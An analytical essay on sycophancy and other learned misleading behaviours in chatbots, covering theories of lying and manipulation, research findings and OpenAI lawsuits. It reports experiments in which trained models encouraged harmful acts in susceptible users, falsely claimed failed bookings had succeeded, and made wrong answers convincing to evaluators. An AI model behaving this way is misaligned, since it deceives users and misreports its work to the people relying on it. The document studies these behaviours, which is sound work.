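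This account closely fits learned flattery. Training on approval makes an answer more common because people like it, whether or not it shows them a reason. Some flattering answers do contain good reasons, but the cause is the same as in the politician's speech. The account fits less well when training also rewards accuracy, because training then partly favours answers that reveal reasons.

### What the accounts say about the four cases

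The table shows whether each account applies to each case. "With an aim" means that the account applies only if the model, or someone behind it, was trying to produce the result.

| Account | Dropped answer | Inflated praise | House survey | Angry message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying | Yes, if the model still favours the right answer | Yes, if it rates the plan poorly elsewhere | No | No |
| Misleading | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if she takes sympathy for advice |
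| Indifference to truth | Yes, if it would agree with any claim | Yes, if it would praise any plan | Yes, about the overall picture | Hardly, as it claims so little |
| Bypassed reason (strict) | No | No | No | No |
| Hidden influence | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Trickery | With an aim | With an aim | With an aim | With an aim |
| Pressure | No, the user applies it | No | No | No |
| Carelessness about reasons | Weakly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

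The chatbot was dishonest but barely manipulative when it abandoned its correct statement and confirmed the man's mistaken belief about antibiotics, because he already held that belief before he asked. If it had added a made-up reason, such as a recent change in medical advice, it would have given him new grounds for the belief, and the case for manipulation would be much stronger.

The inflated praise and the summary of the house survey are both dishonest and manipulative, though the summary is dishonest only in the broader sense that includes misleading someone with true statements. The chatbot never lied, but the buyer wanted to know whether the house was sound, and the summary gave him a false impression of its condition.

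The angry message is the only case that can be manipulative without being dishonest, and it is also the most doubtful. A good friend might use the same words. Being forgotten does hurt, so there is a real reason for the sympathy, and comforting people isn't manipulation. Du and colleagues contrast sycophancy with empathy, which involves understanding the other person's situation and not just echoing their feelings. You can't tell from one reply whether it is sycophancy or empathy.

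Klenk's account suggests how to tell them apart. If the chatbot sympathises because she is hurt, it should also be ready to mention any obvious reason to wait until morning. If it sympathises because sympathy scores well and doubts score badly, it will tend to leave that reason out, however serious the consequences. So the verdict depends on how the chatbot responds across many conversations, about both harmless and rash plans. The inflated praise has to be judged the same way, since calling a plan "outstanding" is honest if the plan deserves it.

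### Whether a model without aims can do either

A sceptic can object to the whole table on the grounds that lying and manipulating require a purpose, and a language model has none. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu, whose position Liang and colleagues discuss, hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and attribute the bullshit to the designers' intentions.

Liang and colleagues reply that a model has an "effective belief", which researchers can read from its probabilities, and an "effective intent", the outcomes it prioritises. The shopping assistant behaved as if it knew that the feature was missing and wanted to please the shopper. The reply is more convincing for belief than for intent. Measured beliefs can predict a model's answers to other questions. But a pattern of pleasing answers could come from an aim or from a habit, and tests of machine intent haven't yet distinguished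 between the two in cases of flattery.

If the sceptic is right about aims, "trickery" no longer applies, and neither does "lying", at least on the usual view that a liar wants people to believe him. "Misleading" still applies, because a map can mislead a walker without anyone intending it to, and the house survey misleads the buyer in the same way. "Hidden influence" can also apply if we use it to describe the effect, regardless of whether anyone is hiding anything.

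Indifference to truth is a harder case. Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, in which the speaker misleads people about his motives, from "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. A model without aims can't produce the hard kind. It could produce the soft kind, but so could a parrot that repeats "outstanding", and the parrot isn't bullshitting anyone. People don't ask parrots to assess business plans, whereas companies offer chatbots as a source of answers, which leads the woman to read the praise as an assessment.

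The objection that a model has no aims is harder to answer on Klenk's account, which treats manipulation as a kind of negligence. Only someone capable of taking care can be negligent. A model without aims presumably can't take care, but the people who trained it can. They chose a method of influencing users, and if they rewarded approval without checking whether the answers gave people reasons, "negligent" describes them better than it describes the model. So even if the model didn't manipulate the user, its developers may have.

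So a model without aims can mislead people but can't lie to them. This matters less to the user than it seems to, because the buyer ends up with the same damp house whether or not the model that wrote the summary aimed to deceive. It matters more to the people who have to fix the model, because an aim would be harder to remove than a habit. Shi, Zhang and colleagues expect better training signals to reduce behavioural deception, but think that reducing strategic deception would also require limits on a model's objectives and on what it knows about its situation.

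### Why correcting facts is not enough

A developer who trained a chatbot to keep its correct answers would fix only one of the four cases, the one in which the chatbot drops a correct answer. This training would solve the whole problem if all sycophancy were false agreement.

The findings on separability suggest that correcting sycophantic agreement might not even affect praise. When Vennemeyer and colleagues changed sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B by an average of 16.6 percentage points, the other behaviours changed by about 1 point. A crude intervention against agreement could also make the model contradict users who are right. These results come mainly from simple, artificial exchanges. On harder questions, the strongest intervention only reduced the rate at which the model endorsed users' misinformation from 49.8% to 45.3%.

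Sycophancy may need more than one remedy, and a remedy that works on one company's model may need redesigning for another's. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, trained a simple detector to recognise when a model gives in over a fact, then tested it on cases where the model adopts the user's opinion. In Gemma-3-12B the detector scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the two kinds of sycophancy seem to share most of their representation. In Llama-3.1-8B the score fell from 0.91 on facts to 0.61 on opinions. Baez and colleagues could reduce the Llama model's opinion sycophancy to 7% by adjusting the two kinds separately, compared with 14% when they treated them as one.

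To test whether a model's summaries of house surveys are complete, a developer could put known defects into a hundred survey reports and count how many the summaries mention, first for a reader who gives no opinion and then for one who is keen to buy. If the second group of summaries mentions fewer defects, the model is selecting facts to suit the reader. Few existing tests would catch this. Shi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks for deception and found that all 50 test for fabrication, nine test for omission, and only three touch on framing that is true but misleading.

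This gap could matter more as models become more accurate. In the shopping experiment, Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language worsened people's purchases. After training on satisfaction, the harm from paltering (misleading people with true statements) nearly doubled and exceeded the harm from unverified claims. If a developer penalises only falsehoods, a model can still win approval by paltering. Asking models to reason step by step before answering tended to increase paltering and empty rhetoric.

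To reduce the inflated praise, the developer can compare what a model tells an author about their work with what it says when the same work is presented as a stranger's, and train it to close the gap. Praise should depend on the quality of the work, because a model that never praises anyone is as uninformative as one that always does. Telling users that the praise is automatic probably won't be enough. Du and colleagues cite experiments in which people responded warmly to a computer's flattery even when they recognised that it was insincere.

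The angry message contains nothing for a fact-checker to correct, and removing the sympathy would make the chatbot worse. Ye and colleagues warn that broad measures against emotional responsiveness could eliminate support that people in distress need. A better remedy is for the chatbot to tell the woman that her anger makes sense and also ask whether she would still want to send the message tomorrow. To check that a model does this, a developer would have to score, separately from accuracy and warmth, whether it raises an obvious reason for caution before someone does something hard to undo.

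## Other learned behaviours put to the same test

Training can also teach a model to mislead people in ways that have little to do with flattery. In experiments, models that were never told to do so have learned to encourage drug use in the users who welcome it, to defend wrong answers more convincingly and to invent selling points for products. Comparing these behaviours with an ordinary factual error helps show what makes a learned behaviour resemble a dark pattern.

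### Five questions

The arguments about flattery come down to five questions, which apply to any behaviour that nobody specified:

1. Does it steer users towards a particular belief or choice?
2. Does it cost them something, such as money, health or a fair chance to judge for themselves?
3. Does the provider gain from it?
4. Did feedback select it, meaning that training or testing favoured it because it scored well?
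5. Did the provider keep it after learning about it?

The first three questions are about effects, and the last two take the place of intent. A behaviour that feedback selected serves a goal the provider chose. If the provider knew about a behaviour and kept it, that was a decision, however the behaviour began. A reasonable rule is that a behaviour counts as a dark pattern if the answer is yes to the first three questions and to at least one of the last two. This is narrower than California's regulation, which doesn't require that the business gain.

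Suppose a browser update hides the cancellation link on a shop's website. The fault steers customers into paying for another month, which costs them money and benefits the shop. But the fault wasn't selected by feedback, so it doesn't count as a dark pattern under this test until a manager learns of it and leaves it in place.

### Behaviour that wins approval

Five months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what a chatbot might learn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had other language models play the users and rate its answers, then retrained it on those ratings over several rounds.

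The researchers chose four settings in which they expected problems. In one, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rated encouragement highly. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the users couldn't see. The third involved advice on trying something harmful for the first time, and the fourth involved questions about politics.

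Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use, violence and theft, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. It also told users that failed bookings had gone through.

At first, every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic, especially in therapy. So the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful wishes, while giving the others appropriate advice. The descriptions included hints that the susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the targeting persisted when the researchers removed those hints.

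A company could easily miss this behaviour. In an A/B test with 1,000 such users, about 20 would get harmful advice, and they would tend to press thumbs-up, so the test would record an improvement. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored no worse than the original.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding conversations from safety datasets hardly helped in the therapy setting, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, although it improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage people from travelling instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

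Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This could be evidence of a plan to manipulate people for their own supposed benefit, but the researchers warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

No real users took part, and the researchers call the harmful-advice setting unrealistic. OpenAI's April 2025 update used real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but many people noticed its flattery within days, so it doesn't confirm that such training leads to hidden targeting. It doesn't rule out targeting either, because the few people targeted might have been pleased with their answers. Chatbots with memory also have the kind of information about users that the simulated chatbot relied on.

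People can also reward an answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by comparing two models before and after training on rewards that imitated human judgments. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. The other wrote programs, and 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

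For the questions, the researchers tried one reward model based on evaluations of similar arguments and another based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward counted any program that passed the two easiest tests as correct, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

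| Task and source of the reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, evaluations of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's, so they hadn't become careless. For the questions, they earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for an incorrect one, so being misled cost them money.

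The trained question-answering model supported its wrong answers with more plausible invented evidence, such as statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, which left evaluators more dependent on their own tests. One of its programs passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3%.

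Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct answers. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is unusually good evidence on the fourth question because it shows that flaws in the human-like reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, produced the behaviour.

The fifth question is awkward here because developers may also mistake wrong answers for right ones. Wen and colleagues tried an automated detector that had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a deliberately sabotaged model, but it did little better than chance on the model they studied. If a company had to know about a behaviour before it could count as a dark pattern, the company would be better protected from that charge the more thoroughly its model fooled its staff. This is a good reason to let selection by feedback count even when the company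 doesn't know about the behaviour.

Both 2024 experiments used models that were small even then. Liang and colleagues later found a similar result in their shopping assistant. After training on user satisfaction, its claims changed far more than its measured beliefs.

### Training to win customers and votes

A business might train a model directly on sales instead of approval. El and Zou (2025) simulated this with product pitches in *Moloch's Bargain*, and ran similar simulations with campaign speeches and social media posts. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and instructed them to stay faithful to the source material.

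Each model wrote competing messages, and GPT-4o-mini chose among them while playing 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the models to imitate the chosen messages. In a second version, they also trained the models to predict the characters' comments.

GPT-4o checked the messages for misleading sales claims and for numbers that weren't in the source. The table shows the percentage of messages with each fault.

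| Fault | Model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading claims in product pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Misleading claims in product pitches | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Added numbers in campaign speeches | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Added numbers in campaign speeches | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Added numbers in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
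| Added numbers in social media posts | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Most of the rates rose, but they started low. The abstract's "188.6% more disinformation" refers to Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% on social media, where Llama's rate fell. After training on winners alone, Qwen's misleading pitches increased by 57%, from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15.

The faults also varied in seriousness. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description and could matter to a buyer. Another fault was changing the death toll in a bombing from "at least 78" to 80.

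El and Zou also replaced the characters with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misleading pitches again increased on average, as did populist language in speeches. But the use of added numbers in speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of dangerous acts on social media fell slightly.

The trained models were more persuasive, at least in some cases. After training with comments, Llama's pitches won 55.9% of simulated contests against the untrained version's pitches. Real people also preferred the trained version's pitches, in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is a useful check on the simulation, but only 38 people made those choices, and El and Zou's significance test treats each choice as independent.

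It is much less clear that deception won the sales. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6% of the trained Llama model's pitches as misleading. Even if all of those pitches won, and each would have had a 50% chance of winning without the deception, they would add only 1.3 percentage points to the win rate, which rose by 5.9. Qwen's misleading pitches increased, but it won hardly any more sales. Feedback may have selected for livelier or more detailed writing, with false claims as a by-product.

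El and Zou also tried to train one of OpenAI's models through the training service the company offers customers. OpenAI's system rejected the election data as unsafe but accepted the sales and social media data.

### Deceptive web pages that nobody asked for

Chatbots also write websites, which can contain familiar dark patterns. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (2024), Krauß, McGill and colleagues asked 20 people to use ChatGPT to build a page for a fictitious shoe shop. Half made a product catalogue and half a checkout with a newsletter sign-up. Participants then asked ChatGPT twice to improve the page's results, for example by making customers more likely to buy the shop's own shoe. The researchers excluded anyone who requested particular design elements or used words such as "force".

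Only 6 of the 20 first drafts contained a deceptive design, but all 20 final versions did, with an average of five each. ChatGPT added invented customer reviews, unexplained discounts, time-limited offers and newsletter boxes that were already ticked. One page included a claim that the shop had sold more than 10,000 units of a shoe that didn't exist. ChatGPT gave no warnings about these features, and only four participants raised concerns about the finished pages. In a smaller check, the researchers found similar designs in pages from Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

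A plausible explanation for the increase is that participants asked for more sales, though not for deception, and a designer given the same instruction might also add a countdown timer. Some of the invented reviews may have been placeholders that a real shop would replace.

A larger follow-up removed the request for sales from some of its prompts. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) had four newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, produce 1,080 parts of shopping websites, such as search boxes and cancellation forms. When the prompt mentioned no one's interests, about 53% of the parts contained a deceptive design. Instructions to maximise sales and similar business measures raised this to about 68%, while instructions to follow principles of user-friendly design reduced it only to about 47%. All 72 banners advertising deals contained a deceptive design, compared with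 about 6% of search panels.

Those rates depend on a broad definition. About a fifth of the designs that Chen and colleagues counted used colour to encourage an action, such as a bright red button, which doesn't necessarily impair anyone's choice. Others lacked features such as a privacy notice or a way to remove items from the cart. A missing notice can mislead people, but it may be missing because the model was asked for only one part of a website. No shoppers used the pages, so neither study measured whether the designs changed what people bought.

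These designs most likely come from the training data, which contains many websites with dark patterns, but the models didn't reproduce the patterns in the same proportions. Chen and colleagues compare their results with the crawl of 11,000 shopping sites, in which 91% of the dark patterns used social pressure or urgency, such as claims of low stock. In the generated pages, 14% did, and most of the rest used layout, colour or missing information. Part of the difference is probably due to the crawler, which searched for text and would rarely detect a misleading colour.

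Feedback may still have selected some of these designs before any model existed. Countdown timers are common partly because shops tested them and kept the ones that increased sales. A model that copies a timer also copies the result of those tests, even if nobody rewarded the model for deceiving a shopper.

Whether these pages pass the test depends on who counts as the provider. The shop would gain from extra sales, and once its manager sees the fake reviews and publishes them, the page is a dark pattern in the ordinary sense. OpenAI earns nothing from the shoes. It could gain indirectly if web designers give high ratings to pages that promise more sales, and most participants were satisfied with their pages. But Krauß and colleagues didn't test whether such ratings had shaped ChatGPT's designs.

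### Confident guessing

Chatbots sometimes state false things confidently when they don't know the answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to students guessing in a hard exam. Some errors arise in early training because the model can't tell certain false statements from true ones. They persist because most tests of these models give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

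Suppose a model is 30% sure of the year a minor poet was born. If a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores zero. A developer who trains for high scores will therefore get a model that guesses. If a wrong answer instead loses a point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so admitting uncertainty scores better. Kalai and colleagues recommend changing the scoring of the existing tests that dominate leaderboards, because adding a few new tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

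Guessing shares several features with flattery. It misleads people, sometimes with serious consequences, and providers gain from the higher test scores it brings. Human raters may reward it too, since they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). Providers know their models guess and continue to sell them.

A provider can't remove every false statement, which weakens that last point. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The fifth question therefore has to be whether a provider left in place something it could reasonably have reduced.

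But guessing fails the first question. A user who is given the wrong birth year for a poet ends up with a false belief, but the provider has no reason to prefer that year to any other. The errors don't push users towards a purchase, a longer conversation or a better opinion of themselves.

Guesses steer people when they consistently lean one way. Suppose a hotel chatbot doesn't know which rooms have a bath. If it guesses at random, some guests will be disappointed and others will needlessly book elsewhere. If it always says that the room has one, the hotel gains bookings from its wrong answers. The shopping assistant studied by Liang and colleagues showed a similar bias after training on satisfaction, usually promising features that it had no information about. Researchers can therefore distinguish random guessing from steering by checking whether a model's errors favour the provider more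 often than chance would explain.

### Which behaviours pass

The table applies the five questions to each behaviour. The experimental models in the first three rows were never products, so the fifth question doesn't yet apply to them.

| Behaviour | Steers users? | Costs them? | Provider gains? | Feedback selected it? | Kept once known? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting susceptible users | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Higher ratings | Yes | Not applicable | Would pass in a product |
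| Making wrong answers convincing | Yes, towards accepting them | Yes | Higher approval | Yes | Not applicable | Would pass in a product |
| Misleading sales pitches | Yes | If the false claim matters | More sales in some cases | Unclear | Not applicable | Undecided |
| Deceptive web pages (shop as provider) | Yes, for the clearer cases | Probably | Probably | Not shown | Yes, if the shop knowingly publishes them | Pass if the shop knows |
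| Deceptive web pages (model developer as provider) | Yes, for the clearer cases | Probably | Not shown | Not shown | Unclear | Fail on present evidence |
| Confident guessing | No | Yes | Higher test scores | Yes | Partly | Fail |

The question about steering does the most to limit the category. Without it, confident guessing would count as a dark pattern, and so could any error that happened to score well. The question about the provider's gain matters mainly for the web pages, where the company that made the model and the shop that uses the page have different interests.

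Shoppers deserve protection from deception whoever profits from it, but that doesn't make the model's developer responsible for a dark pattern. The developer's row would change to a pass if researchers showed that approval from web designers had taught the model to add fake reviews and had brought the developer business.

The fifth question could decide whether the misleading pitches are a dark pattern, even if researchers never establish what the feedback selected for. A seller might deploy a tuned model in good faith and later find that it invents materials for watch cases. If the seller corrects the claims, the episode was a product fault, but if the seller leaves them because the pitches sell, the behaviour meets the test for a dark pattern, even if most of the extra sales came from better writing.

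## Who is responsible for a behaviour nobody specified

A shop manager who knowingly publishes fake reviews is responsible for them, even if a chatbot wrote them. When training teaches a chatbot to flatter people, it is harder to identify anyone who is responsible in the same way, because the people involved only pressed a thumbs-up button, adjusted a weight or approved an update.

### The responsibility gap

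In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. He started from the common view that people are responsible for something only if they had some control over it and could foresee it. The maker of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions, because the machine follows rules its maker wrote. A learning machine changes its own rules, so its maker may be unable to predict or control its behaviour. The machine can't be held responsible either, because it isn't a moral agent. Matthias called this a "responsibility gap" and thought that society would have to accept it or stop using such machines.

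His argument works best for a machine that keeps learning after its maker has handed it over. OpenAI trained and tested its April 2025 version of GPT-4o before releasing it, so staff could talk to the model that users were going to get. They couldn't predict every compliment, but responsibility doesn't require that. Someone who rewards a dog for barking is responsible for the noise, even without choosing any particular bark. OpenAI chose the rewards, their weights and the version to release, and it was able to withdraw that version within days.

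It is even less plausible that nobody could have foreseen the flattery. Researchers had known about the risk since 2021, and OpenAI had clearly thought about it, because its Model Spec discouraged sycophancy. Staff may not have foreseen how strong the flattery would be, but that doesn't explain why they launched without a test for it.

There could still be a gap in responsibility when a behaviour is new to everyone. In 2024, Williams and colleagues trained a simulated chatbot that learned to target the 2% of users who would welcome harmful advice, and standard tests did not detect it. Before anyone had published such a result, a company whose chatbot did this could fairly have said that it had no way of knowing, but that excuse is much weaker now.

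### What each candidate controlled and knew

It would be unfair to blame the users who pressed thumbs-up. They helped teach the model to flatter, but each of them gave only a few ratings among a great many. They were telling OpenAI that they liked an answer, not that everyone should get more answers like it, and they didn't know how the company would use their ratings.

If a user has watched a chatbot praise every idea they put to it, and then invests their savings in another idea because the chatbot praised that one too, they are partly responsible for the loss, though not for the flattery.

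The engineers who set the reward weights had far more control, because changing the weights can make a model more flattering even if people's ratings stay the same. They also worked in the field that had produced the research on sycophancy. In their defence, the combined effect of several changes is hard to predict, and setting a weight doesn't by itself release a model to the public.

On the published evidence, the people who approved the launch bear more responsibility than the engineers. Even without understanding reinforcement learning, they could have noticed the gushing praise by talking to the model or listening to colleagues who had. They knew that some testers were uneasy, and they could have delayed the update.

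Outsiders don't know exactly who these people were. Nick Turley oversaw the update, but OpenAI mostly uses "we" in its posts. Georgetown Law's questions for AI companies include who authorises a release, which executive answers for sycophancy, and how far that executive's pay depends on user growth or on daily messages per active user. The question about pay is a good one because an executive who earns more when people chat more has a reason to avoid examining closely why they chat.

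A firm that builds on someone else's model, such as one that sells a study coach, usually can't change the reward weights and may know little about the training. But it writes the coach's instructions and can test the coach on bad essays before selling it. Telling the model to be warm and encouraging may make matters worse, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that such instructions can increase errors.

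The model produced the words, but it didn't choose its training or its release. Even good evidence that it was aiming for approval wouldn't excuse the developer, just as a zoo is responsible when its tiger bites someone on purpose. Blaming the model would also achieve very little. It has no money to compensate anyone, and engineers can retrain it without deciding whether it deserved blame.

### The problem of many hands

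Many people are therefore partly responsible for a behaviour that nobody specified. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about government, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for the outcome. He argued that officials are still personally responsible for their own contributions.

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all contributed, so everyone could blame someone else. Nissenbaum also noticed that people tend to blame the computer or treat bugs as inevitable. Calling a model's flattery "emergent" can become the same kind of excuse for its developers.

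Thompson's approach separates people whom a phrase like "OpenAI knew" lumps together. A tester who clearly reported the flattery did what the job required. A manager who heard the report and didn't pass it on is responsible for that silence, even if somebody else made the final decision.

Blame is also different from the duty to repair and the duty to compensate. Suppose a water company maintains its pipes well, but one bursts and floods a cellar. Perhaps nobody is to blame, but the company still has to mend the pipe, and it may be fair to make it pay for the damage, since it earns money from running pipes under people's houses.

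Blame for a model's flattery depends on what particular people knew and could have done. The duty to fix the flattery falls on whoever can fix it. If the flaw comes from the model's training, that is the developer, even if the flaw arose innocently. A firm that sells a study coach built on the model can rewrite the coach's instructions or switch to another model. The duty to compensate can fall on the company that profits from the risk, even if nobody has established which employee was at fault.

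Compensating people for harm is no substitute for establishing who is to blame, though. Nissenbaum favoured strict liability for software, under which a producer pays for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, but she wanted to keep liability separate from accountability. A company might settle a lawsuit without explaining who ignored a warning.

### Whom users hold responsible

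Shi and colleagues asked their 34 participants who was responsible when a chatbot's answer seemed manipulative. The participants' views depended on the scenario, whereas earlier research had found that people overwhelmingly blame the company for dark patterns on ordinary websites and apps.

When a chatbot posed as a licensed mental health counsellor, 22 participants held the company responsible, eight the model and two the user. When a chatbot supplied doubtful academic references, 13 named the model, 11 the company and two the user. When a chatbot flattered someone with an inflated estimate of their IQ, six held the user responsible. One participant said users are "also responsible because they just blindly trust" the chatbot.

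A fake licence number may look like something a company arranged, while a made-up reference may look like a malfunction. Flattery only works if the user believes it, which may be why more people blamed the user for it. But only 17 of the 34 participants, all regular chatbot users, recognised the flattery as manipulative, so it is harsh to blame people for trusting it. One woman, who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5, said she would immediately assume that the chatbot was right and that she was in the top 1–2%. Holding users responsible for seeing through flattery puts most of the responsibility on people like her.

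Another participant thought the company and the model were both responsible, but that the company's disclaimer put it "in a grey area". A warning that a chatbot can make mistakes doesn't tell people that its mistakes tend to be in their favour. The study shows how a small group of young adults assigned responsibility, and most of them presumably knew little about who does what in training.

### Lawsuits that name sycophancy

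Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide that spring. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and coached him towards suicide, and that sycophancy was one of the features that made it dangerous.

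Seven more suits followed in November. The plaintiffs' lawyers claim that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). If such warnings exist, some staff foresaw the problem before the model's release in May 2024, almost a year before the April update.

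OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam Raine's death. In a November 2025 filing, the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the filing.

On 3 February 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) covers the Raine case and one brought by Allan Brooks, who came to believe he had made a great mathematical discovery. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of the suits, including five that concern deaths and two that involve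 minors. Coordination lets one court deal with the questions the cases share, but it doesn't mean the court has found any of the allegations to be true.

More suits arrived in October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists four new private cases, which the lawyers expect to join the coordinated ones, alongside the complaints from eight state attorneys general, who also cite sycophancy. Two of the private plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Their lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say both are recovering.

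Another October suit concerns Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old Amazon engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure medication and praised her for refusing a blood test that could have revealed the falling dose. She died in February 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking but had not yet answered in court.

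### Why these claims don't require intent

The plaintiffs often accuse OpenAI of deliberate manipulation, but several of their claims, such as negligence, could succeed without proof of that. The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *AB 316 (Krell)*, quotes the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". For a flattering chatbot, the main question would be whether a reasonable developer would have tested for sycophancy or held back the release. The research published before 2025 helps the plaintiffs because it makes the risk easier to foresee.

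In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The case was about social media and doesn't settle anything about chatbots, but it shows that jurors will accept the argument that a technology company was negligent in designing its product.

A design-defect claim under strict liability focuses on the product rather than the company's conduct. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes the Raines' argument that ChatGPT wasn't as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Under this test, flattery could become harder to sue over once everybody has heard that chatbots flatter people, because customers may stop expecting anything better.

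California courts also use a second test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible. A plaintiff could point to less flattering versions of the same chatbot. OpenAI could answer that safer versions had drawbacks, which was its reason for keeping the flattering March version of GPT-4o. Wan's parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build the safeguard their child needed, because its Model Spec already made the ban on reproducing copyrighted text a firm rule that users couldn't override, but gave the guidance on medical advice less authority.

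Strict liability for a defective design applies only to products, and OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is one. It made that argument in October 2026 in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

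In a 2025 case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge treated the app as a product where the claims arose from faults in its design, but not where they arose from the "ideas or expressions" it contained (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*). Flattery could fall on either side of this line. A single compliment is plainly expression, but a tendency to praise almost any plan comes from training choices, and an engineer can measure it much like a fault in a car's brakes. A plaintiff therefore has a better chance challenging the tendency than a particular sentence. OpenAI can reply that the tendency is also expression, since it consists entirely of sentences.

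Intent still affects how much a company might have to pay. California allows punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, only for malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include consciously disregarding people's safety, so the plaintiffs have good reason to allege that OpenAI knew about the danger, even where they could win ordinary damages without proving it.

### California's limit on blaming the AI

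California law also bars one version of the responsibility-gap argument. Under AB 316, which became law in October 2025 and took effect in January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff cannot argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

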